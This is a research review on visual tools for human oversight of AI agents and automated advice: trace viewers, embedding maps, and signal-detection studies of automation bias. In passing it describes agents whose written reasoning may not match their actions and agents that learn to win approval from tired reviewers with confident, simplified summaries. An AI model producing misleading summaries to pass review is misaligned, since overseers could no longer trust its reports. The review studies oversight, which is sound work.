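Zahavy and colleagues tried to find out by plotting values from inside the network. They recorded 120,000 moments of play from networks trained on Atari games, with 512 values from the last hidden layer at each moment. They reduced these to 50 values with a standard statistical method, then to two with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items close together, and plotted each moment as a dot. They coloured the dots by features such as the expected reward or the oxygen left, and could click on any dot to see the game at that moment.

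The maps were useful for exploring. In Breakout, one small group of dots came from a bug in the game software that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel in the bricks. Colouring the map by time showed that the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced around without hitting any.

An agent's goals are harder to read from these maps. In Seaquest, a submarine has to rescue divers, and the map separated the moments when it was carrying a diver from those when it wasn't. The separate groups of dots show only that the network's numbers differed when a diver was on board, not that the agent had learned to rescue divers. Its expected reward did not rise when it had a diver or when one was within reach, and it never collected more than two, although the large bonus requires six. It sometimes shot divers, and Zahavy and colleagues inferred from heatmaps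 that it mistook them for enemies, the kind of claim that Atrey and colleagues called unfalsifiable.

Distances on the page are also unreliable, for a reason that is visible in the formula. For each point i, t-SNE calculates how likely every other point j is to be its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the original distance between the points, σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the sum covers every point except i. The method then moves the dots until their positions on the page give similar probabilities.

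Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between two groups, so the other group is three times as far away as a point's own neighbours. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 109, so the other group is now only 4% further away, but the picture stays the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that any t-SNE picture with clear groups could also come from data with almost no separation between them.

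They also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as very far from all the others. In their experiments, distant points often appeared inside an ordinary group. This is a serious fault for oversight, where the unusual case matters most. A developer looking for the delivery robot's unfamiliar street on such a map might see it among the familiar ones.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats the standard advice not to treat gaps between groups as real distances and extends it to UMAP, the similar method behind Ptolemy. Researchers disagree more about whether close neighbours are reliable. *Ptolemy* treats them as reliable because UMAP is designed to preserve them, but Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that any method that draws data in a few dimensions will misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. A developer can avoid relying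 on either view by calculating a point's nearest neighbours from the original numbers and listing them beside the map.

### Timelines, graphs and traces of software agents

A software agent built on a language model receives a request in words, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action. Its log, or trace, records these steps in order and is often too long to read comfortably. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a team of five agents exchanged 71 messages, totalling over 6,000 words, to answer one question about baseball, and their answer was wrong.

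The simplest picture of a trace is a timeline. *Agent ATO* (2026) draws each step of a coding agent as a rectangle, from left to right, with separate rows that highlight searching, reading, writing and running code. The timeline shows the order of the steps but not the time they took, so a test that ran for an hour can look no longer than a brief file read.

Action graphs show which steps depended on which. *Atlas* (2026) describes one such tool, AgentTrails, which turns a log into a graph connecting the agent's tool calls with the files and other results they used or produced. An overseer who finds a wrong figure in a report can follow the arrows back to the spreadsheet it came from. The arrows show how items are related, but two boxes may be close together only because there was room.

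In a message network, agents are points and their messages are lines, which shows who communicates with whom but not how a conversation developed. AGDebugger, a tool by Epperson and colleagues, instead shows a column of rectangles, one per message, with the newest at the bottom. If a user edits an old message and restarts the agents from there, a second column appears beside the original so the user can compare what followed in each version.

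None of these pictures shows a goal directly. A trace may include the agent's written plan, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A box labelled "goal" therefore shows what the agent wrote, and overseers need another test to find out whether the agent was pursuing that goal.

### What people found with the tools

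*AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) visualises a simulated town in which 25 characters, each run by a language model, talk and go about their day. It draws each character as a coloured curve, with time running across the page and places stacked vertically, and pulls two curves closer together when their characters interact. A curve's height therefore depends partly on where the character is and partly on whether it is interacting with another, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

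Fourteen people used both AgentLens and a replay of the simulated town with text logs. They were significantly faster and more accurate with AgentLens on questions about individual characters. On questions about interactions, it cut the average time by 78% in one task and 53% in another. Nine of the 14 traced how news of a party spread through the town, which nearly all of them thought impossible with the replay. One participant noticed a real fault in the simulation, where a character could observe someone in the next room through a wall.

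The links AgentLens draws between causes and effects need to be interpreted more carefully. Some come from the log, which may record that an agent used a particular memory. Where the log has no such record, AgentLens compares the wording of earlier and later entries, and treats an earlier entry as a possible cause if the two are similar enough. This can link entries when neither caused the other, such as two entries about a party that are similar because both characters read the same poster. The method would also miss a real cause described in different words. Participants rated the cause tracing 4 out of 5 for being expected and credible, but a plausible link would get a good rating even if it was wrong.

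AgentLens also divides each curve into a few long activities and deliberately ignores brief changes. This suits a novelist who spends the morning writing, but if an agent edits documents for three hours and deletes a database in one second, the summary could easily be "editing documents". Users can zoom in for more detail, but they need a reason to zoom in at that point.

AGDebugger's results were more modest. Six people looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked the overview picture and the ability to restart from an earlier message. They described the errors equally well with both versions. They found, for instance, that one agent had misread a table of statistics and that the agents kept falling back on a famous player instead of the right one. People spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried any edits, so the overview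 picture did not remove the need to read.

Eight others then had 30 minutes and a list of the known errors to steer a failed run to the correct answer. Two succeeded. Both had changed an early message, one telling the agents to write code instead of searching the web and the other telling them to sort a table first. The eight rated the ability to restart at 4.9 out of 5 and the overview picture at 4.1.

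The preference for restarting makes sense because, like emptying Market Street for the delivery robots, it lets people change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes. Language models can respond differently each time, though, so Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating an edit to check that the result wasn't luck. They also point out that nobody can unsend an email. An overseer can safely rerun only actions that the software can undo or carry out on a copy.

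Two newer studies also favour pictures. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten real traces. They were faster and more accurate with pictures from a tool called VibeTrace than with a coding agent's ordinary log. The questions covered what the agent had done, where it went wrong and why, which is close to what a reviewer needs to know. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) had only five participants, who all preferred its pictures to a command-line viewer. Their tasks included finding a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times. The researchers concede that such tasks may favour visual search. A short program could also find these runs without a picture.

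### Robot teams as task graphs

A team of robots moves through real space, but a supervisor may care more about who does which job and in what order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* shows this as a graph. Each box is a task, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow means one task came before another. Suppose robot 1 clears debris, robot 2 fights a fire, and the two then rescue a victim together. Arrows run from the debris and fire tasks to the rescue, but no arrow connects the first two tasks, because neither robot's record shows which came first. Tasks drawn side by side did not necessarily happen at the same time.

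The software builds the graph from each robot's list of completed tasks in a single run, then removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. An arrow therefore records the order of tasks in that run, which may not be required. If robot 1 always clears debris before fetching water, the graph looks the same whether or not the debris was blocking the tap. Leaving the debris out of the simulation would show whether it was.

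With nine robots and seven tasks, each graph had eight boxes, compared with 534 for an older kind of graph that showed every robot's possible sequences separately. But the older graphs covered 100 runs together, while each new graph covered only one, and no two runs produced the same graph.

In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older graphs. The researchers had converted the new task graphs into a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, and showed only the older method as graphs. The result therefore isn't evidence that people can read task graphs and, if anything, favours tables.

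The other study gave 21 people written answers to questions such as "what do the robots do after this task?" People made much better predictions with the new answers, which listed tasks that would follow and tasks that might follow, than with the older answers, which listed only tasks that would follow. The lower scores with the older answers are unsurprising, because one sample question asked which tasks could occur next and those answers left out some of the information people needed.

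### Text and pictures for a firefighting robot

Moral considerations are even harder to place on a map. Several small studies at Delft University of Technology used a simulated firefighting robot that makes a decision itself or passes it to a person, depending on how morally sensitive the situation is. In *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, 20 people saw a bar chart of what made a situation sensitive, and another 20 read the same information as text. The text group trusted the robot's abilities slightly more (5.89 versus 5.37 out of 7) and was slightly more satisfied with the explanations.

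The thesis concludes that text can improve supervision and trust, but the groups differed too much for this comparison to be strong evidence. Thirteen people in the text group had a bachelor's degree, compared with one in the chart group, and the text group was already more inclined to trust. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, another project with 40 people, compared pictures shown on demand with pictures that were always visible. In a student poster of the same title, Negrila reports no significant change in interaction quality and suspects that the pictures overloaded people.

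A larger study, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, varied the content of the explanation instead of its format. Its 72 participants took more decisions back from the robot when it explained the possible consequences, especially in the more sensitive situations. An explanation's content may therefore matter more than whether it is a chart or a paragraph. But taking a decision back isn't necessarily the right choice, and these dilemmas have no agreed answers to score people against.

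### Whether better tools are enough

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make oversight worse. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is safe, often by approving one request after another until they stop reading the requests. Agents also produce material faster than users can review it. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. The researchers compare this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice at stepping in as machines become more capable.

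They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents will learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans. A trace viewer that developers tuned for approval could have the same problem, much like the car display that an optimiser tuned to its passengers' ratings.

Tool builders would naturally reply that overseers need better explanations, traces and logs. The studies of AgentLens and VibeTrace partly support this, because people found things in pictures that they missed or found slowly in text. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, calling such work "necessary, but insufficient". They want software that has people record their own view before seeing the agent's, groups related changes for review, and checks an agent's summary against the raw log. But they say no interface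 can fix fatigue by itself, so employers also need to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work unaided. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) addresses part of this problem by treating oversight as a job that should be designed to involve varied skills and have some meaning for the person doing it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected what their agents had produced, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. Showing them every step the agent took would not have helped much, because the missing evidence would have come from a check that nobody had made. The study suggests that a viewer could list each claim in the agent's final report beside the test that would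 have failed if the claim were false, and leave a blank where there was no such test.

The case that oversight wears down the overseer is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from people's own accounts and from studies of tasks such as essay writing. The tool builders' studies were too short for anyone to lose a skill or grow tired of approving things. Participants had about 40 minutes for their tasks with AgentLens and the replay together, and at most half an hour with AGDebugger. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether its overseer is still paying attention. Researchers could use the same method to test their argument, by giving developers a good trace viewer for several months and checking whether they catch as many planted errors at the end as at the start.

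## How visual explanations change what overseers accept and reject

Researchers can plant known errors in a system's advice to test whether overseers are still paying attention. They can also use these errors to measure how much sound advice people accept and how much wrong advice they reject, and whether fuller visual explanations change either number. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of such experiments with simulated drones and other uncrewed vehicles. On the whole, fuller explanations helped people accept sound advice but did not help them reject wrong advice.

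### Measuring acceptance and rejection

Accepting sound advice is a hit, refusing wrong advice is a correct rejection, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Their rates are H, CR and F:

H = sound advice accepted / all sound advice

CR = wrong advice rejected / all wrong advice

F = 1 − CR.

Signal detection theory combines H and F into two more measures. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the overseer tells sound advice from wrong advice. Bias, c, is how far the overseer leans towards accepting or rejecting advice in general:

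d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If d′ is 0, the overseer accepts wrong advice as readily as sound advice. A negative c means the overseer leans towards accepting advice.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them correct. The overseer works first with a plain display and then with a more detailed one. The rates below are invented.

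| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sound advice accepted, out of 800 | 720 | 752 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 200 | 120 | 110 |
| Correct decisions overall | 84% | 86.2% |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 40% | 45% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.68 |
| Bias, c | −0.51 | −0.71 |

Accuracy and sensitivity both improve, but overseers accept ten more errors. Overall accuracy does not reflect this increase because most of the advice is correct, so even an overseer who accepted everything unread would be right 80% of the time.

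### A drone task with faults in the bar graphs

Gegoff and colleagues' interface, which shows two vehicles on a map with bar graphs beside it, belongs to the Western Australian series of experiments. In these experiments, software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and leaves the other as Plan B. The participant has to decide which vehicle is better on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The weights of these three scores vary by mission. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, only one score matters much, but with 45%, 45% and 10%, the participant has to combine two.

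The plain display shows the weights in a table, with taller rows for the more important scores. The fuller display adds which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and bar graphs that show its calculations. A symbol above a bar marks each hazard included in the calculation, with the number added or subtracted. A green border marks the better bar.

The Recommender's mistakes appear in these graphs. Suppose a storm on one drone's path adds 14 minutes to its journey. If the Recommender misses the storm, the drone's bar has no storm symbol and shows the original travel time. If it miscalculates the delay, the bar has the symbol but shows the wrong number, such as 10. Either mistake can put the green border around the wrong bar. Participants can catch either one by comparing the graph with the map, which shows the storm and the correct delay. Some mistakes are too small to change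 which vehicle is better. The researchers included these so that participants couldn't succeed by rejecting the advice whenever they saw a mistake.

### More hits but no more correct rejections

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared the plain display, the fuller display and a version that let people choose between them, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The advice was right on 80% of missions. In the first experiment, the fuller display raised the average hit rate from 0.88 to 0.92 and moved bias from −0.30 to −0.48. Sensitivity and correct rejections did not change significantly, though the correct rejection rate was lowest with the fuller display.

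The researchers suspected that two features of their design had weakened the display's benefits. Participants had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and the two displays alternated unpredictably. The second experiment removed both features. Hits rose again and people made correct decisions faster, but correct rejections still did not improve. The overall effect on sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

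Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with four of the group's earlier experiments. On average, the fuller display raised hits, sensitivity, trust and usability ratings, and it reduced workload and decision time. It also increased the bias towards agreeing with the advice, and it did not raise the correct rejection rate.

The invented example is therefore somewhat more negative than the evidence, because the pooled results show no improvement in stopping errors but no clear decline either. Pooling makes a chance result less likely, but the result may still be specific to this task, since all six experiments used nearly the same one.

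### Displays chosen on demand

Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that people who asked for the fuller display would read it more carefully than people who were given it automatically. When participants could choose, they used it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it caused no delay and added little clutter. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Decisions were no more accurate when people could choose than with either fixed display.

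People in the first experiment chose the fuller display for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others). They chose it on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and on 37% of the rest, which was not a significant difference.

Ships' officers who get explanations only on request may go without them in encounters that look easy but aren't. Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to say that people chose the fuller display too rarely, because they couldn't separate the display's effect on accuracy from the effect of how difficult the missions people chose it for were.

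### Unreliable advice, stated confidence and no advice

The group's 2023 experiment, with 193 participants, varied how often the Recommender was right. Everyone saw bar graphs, but only some also saw the working behind them. People who didn't see the working used sound advice less well when the system was right 65% of the time than when it was right 90% of the time. This difference disappeared among those who saw it. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that showing the working let people judge each recommendation by the information shown with it as well as by the system's record.

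People who saw the system's working still accepted some wrong advice. Their correct rejection rate was 0.76 with the less reliable system and 0.65 with the more reliable one. They appear to have checked less when the system was usually right. The evidence for this is limited, because the broader test for an interaction between display and reliability was not significant. The more reliable system also made mistakes in only 12 of its 120 missions, so each person had few chances to reject wrong advice.

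Displaying the system's confidence, an obvious remedy, did not improve students' overall performance in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). About half of the 131 students saw accurate labels that described the Recommender as "highly" confident, which meant that it was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. The rest saw no confidence labels.

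The labels did influence individual decisions. When the Recommender was highly confident, people accepted 91% of its sound advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, the figures were 87% and 74%. The labels changed how readily people agreed without making them better at telling sound advice from wrong advice. This would be most dangerous when a system is confident because it has missed something, such as the storm with no symbol.

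The fuller display helped more than the labels. Among students who saw no confidence labels, it raised the hit rate from 0.85 to 0.91, while the correct rejection rate barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, accuracy was therefore about 82% with the plain display and 87% with the fuller one. The same students had averaged 84% in training without any advice. Advice apparently helped them little unless they could see the reasoning, although they were still learning the task during training.

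Without a recommendation, overseers might check the graphs more carefully but make worse decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the same displays with and without a recommendation. Without one, the students were slightly better at spotting inaccurate information (94% of judgements correct, against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% of the time, against 89%).

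The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so people and software together did better than either alone. The extra information significantly improved people's choices only when they also had a recommendation. However, the difference between the two effects was not significant, so this doesn't establish that the information works better with a recommendation. Removing the recommendation would still have done more harm than good in this task, since it improved fault spotting by one percentage point but worsened vehicle choice by four.

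### Ships, missiles and convoys

Results vary more on other tasks. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a simulated ship with advice from a program called Caskade. In the first of two experiments, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade took the collision regulations into account, including the rule that a ship should generally turn right to pass behind another. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose version of Caskade ignored the rule.

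They also followed its wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%. Overseers need this combination, and a short briefing may have produced it without any new picture. But the results come from separate studies, both the program and the briefing changed between them, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

The second experiment gave half of its 56 students a confidence score with each recommendation. The scores had no significant effect on how often students followed the advice, on safety or on trust. Students with scores accepted 61% of the wrong advice and those without accepted 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the scores were not very informative, because they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while Caskade's actual accuracy ranged from 59% on the hardest encounters to 100% on the easiest. Students may also have sensed which encounters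 were harder without the scores, since overall they followed 81% of the advice on easy encounters and 64% on hard ones.

Trust only weakly predicted what people did. In the first experiment, its correlation with following the advice was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. The studies that measured passengers' trust in self-driving cars therefore give little indication of when those passengers would take over.

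In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey tested six kinds of picture in a game where 180 people defended cities from missiles, some heading for the cities and others harmless. Each group of 30 saw one kind, and the researchers compared their scores with the same people's scores without help.

| Picture | Change in share of threats hit | Change in share of hits that were on real threats |
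|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Numbers giving the order of priority | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Squares, larger for more urgent threats | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Missiles' predicted paths | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Lines showing the software's plan | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Graph of recent performance | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The squares helped people hit more of the threats but hardly helped them avoid harmless missiles, much like the Western Australian pattern of more hits without more correct rejections. The numbers and the predicted paths helped with both. The paths may have helped people leave harmless missiles alone because they let people check for themselves whether a missile will reach a city.

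Showing the software's plan did the most harm, perhaps because its lines drew attention away from the missiles. When people could also let software aim for them, those with the plan display did so more than people in three of the other groups did. Trust again did not match performance. In the sessions without the aiming software, people with the plan display rated their trust at 4.05 out of 7, while those with the more useful priority numbers rated theirs at 3.72.

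A fuller explanation can also undo the benefit of a simpler one. In the doctoral dissertation *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles while software suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the reasons, and a third saw both, along with how recent the reports behind the reasons were. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the map showed events on the current route but nothing about the suggested one.

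People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software gave its reasons. Messages from a commander sometimes contradicted or updated the map, so people who knew the software's reason could tell when it was out of date. When the software also showed the age of the reports, people went back to accepting more wrong suggestions. Wright attributes this to ambiguity, which is plausible because an old report may still be true, so an overseer can't decide what to do from its age alone.

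In a second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the software's reasons had little effect. This may explain why the fuller display did not help people stop errors in the drone task. Those participants could always see every hazard on the map, so the graphs gave them no new facts about the mission. Wright also found that people with more information about their surroundings rejected more of the software's suggestions, whether or not they saw its reasons. Independent information about the situation may therefore make overseers question a system more than an explanation of its reasoning does.

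The results in the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues are more encouraging. Its 17 experiments generally favoured showing people more, and only two found higher workload. In one experiment on approving plans, showing people more improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections, so the Western Australian pattern is not inevitable.

The benefits of visual explanations were clearest when overseers responded to proposals or supervised a system and could step in, and weaker when they only watched. The review's most worrying result comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators. Displays of what the automation was doing to individual components helped operators respond faster to faults. But when software ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities, they noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant's readings less.

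### Why people agree more

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of checking. The Western Australian researchers mostly explain it as a way of saving effort. People avoided the fuller display even when using it carried no penalty, and they seem to have checked less when the system had a good record. They also decided faster with the fuller display, although it gave them more to read. They may have skipped the checking, or the graphs may have made it easier.

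Detail may also be persuasive in itself. A graph with symbols, numbers and a green border looks like careful work even if it leaves out the storm. If this were the main cause, people should accept more wrong advice with fuller displays than with plain ones. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one earlier experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in which this happened. But the pooled analysis shows no clear increase in accepted errors, so persuasion is unlikely to have a large effect in this task.

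Lack of practice explains some of the results better than others. In the second 2025 experiment, the fuller display made no difference among people who used it in their first 50 missions, but it raised hits and sensitivity among those tested in the last 50. People evidently needed time to learn to use it, but practice didn't improve correct rejections as much.

Part of the "bias" may also be a product of the formula. If the hit rate rises and the false alarm rate stays the same, c becomes more negative, even though people accept no more wrong advice. This is nearly what happened in the 2024 experiment, where c moved from −0.23 to −0.40 while correct rejections stayed level. In signal detection theory, this shift counts as a change in willingness to agree, which assumes that a better display helps equally with sound and wrong advice. But the graphs may make it easier to confirm sound advice,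 because every number then matches the map, than to notice a missing symbol.

The researchers suggest that eye-tracking could help separate these explanations by showing whether people who accepted wrong advice had misunderstood the faulty bar or never looked at it.

### Whether better accuracy is enough

Defenders of fuller displays can point out that people made more correct decisions overall. They can also argue that leaning towards agreement is sensible when a system is usually right. Signal detection theory gives the best bias for an overseer as

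c* = ln[k(1 − r) / r] / d′,

where r is the share of advice that is right and k is the cost of accepting wrong advice divided by the cost of rejecting sound advice. In the 2024 experiment, r was 0.75, and average sensitivity with the fuller display and no confidence labels was 2.18. If both mistakes cost the same, the best bias is about −0.50. The students' average was −0.40, so by this rough calculation they should have agreed slightly more often. Pharmer and colleagues describe a similar finding in earlier research, that people rely more on better systems but less than the improvement warrants.

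If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the best bias shifts to about +0.55, which means leaning towards rejection. In the invented example, the fuller display gains 32 correct acceptances and loses ten correct rejections, so it is better only if an accepted error does less than 3.2 times as much harm as a needless refusal. For a ship's officer, refusing a sound manoeuvre usually causes a delay or a detour, while accepting a bad one can cause a collision.

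In the 2025 drone experiments, k was 1 because accepting wrong advice and rejecting sound advice reduced a student's bonus by the same amount if they led to the wrong vehicle. High-risk missions raised both penalties together, so the students had no particular reason to be suspicious of the advice. An experiment that penalised accepting wrong advice much more than rejecting sound advice would show whether people can use the fuller display to stop errors when they have reason to.

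Based on the measured results, the fuller display is still better for most purposes, because it raised hits and saved time with no demonstrated loss of correct rejections. The results do not justify installing it as a safeguard against wrong advice.

### Students in short tasks and professionals on long watches

Experiments with students are good for comparing displays because researchers know the right answer to every mission, can give everyone nearly the same problems, and can recruit enough people to detect a difference of a few percentage points. Few studies of professionals can do this.

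However, the students worked in conditions unusually favourable for catching errors. In the drone experiments, the advice was typically wrong once in every four or five missions, and participants received feedback after each decision and had no other tasks. An officer on watch may see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one, while doing other work and receiving no feedback. If the correct rejection rate falls when a system is right 90% of the time instead of 65%, it could fall further at 99.9%, but these experiments can't show by how much.

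These studies also can't show what happens when people become tired or bored over weeks of work. The sessions in Western Australia lasted two to two and a half hours, with breaks, and Pharmer and colleagues' students spent about 45 minutes on the task at their own computers. Wright had to dismiss three of the 76 recruits in the first convoy experiment because they fell asleep. Dismissing them was reasonable for a study of explanations, but it removed the people who behaved most like tired overseers on a night shift.

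Professionals also have advantages. A navigator may recognise a bad manoeuvre at once, without comparing numbers on a graph. Only four of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used experts, and two of those counted ordinary car drivers as experts. Studies of professionals, including the one with 34 navigators, have generally favoured fuller displays, but their participants often supervised a process rather than accepting or rejecting separate pieces of advice, so the results are hard to convert into hits and correct rejections.

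If a system makes one wrong recommendation in 1,000, a researcher would need about 20,000 decisions to observe 20 natural errors, which would take too long. In ship and control-room simulators, trainers can instead plant a few errors among many hours of sound advice and record which ones the professionals stop with each display.
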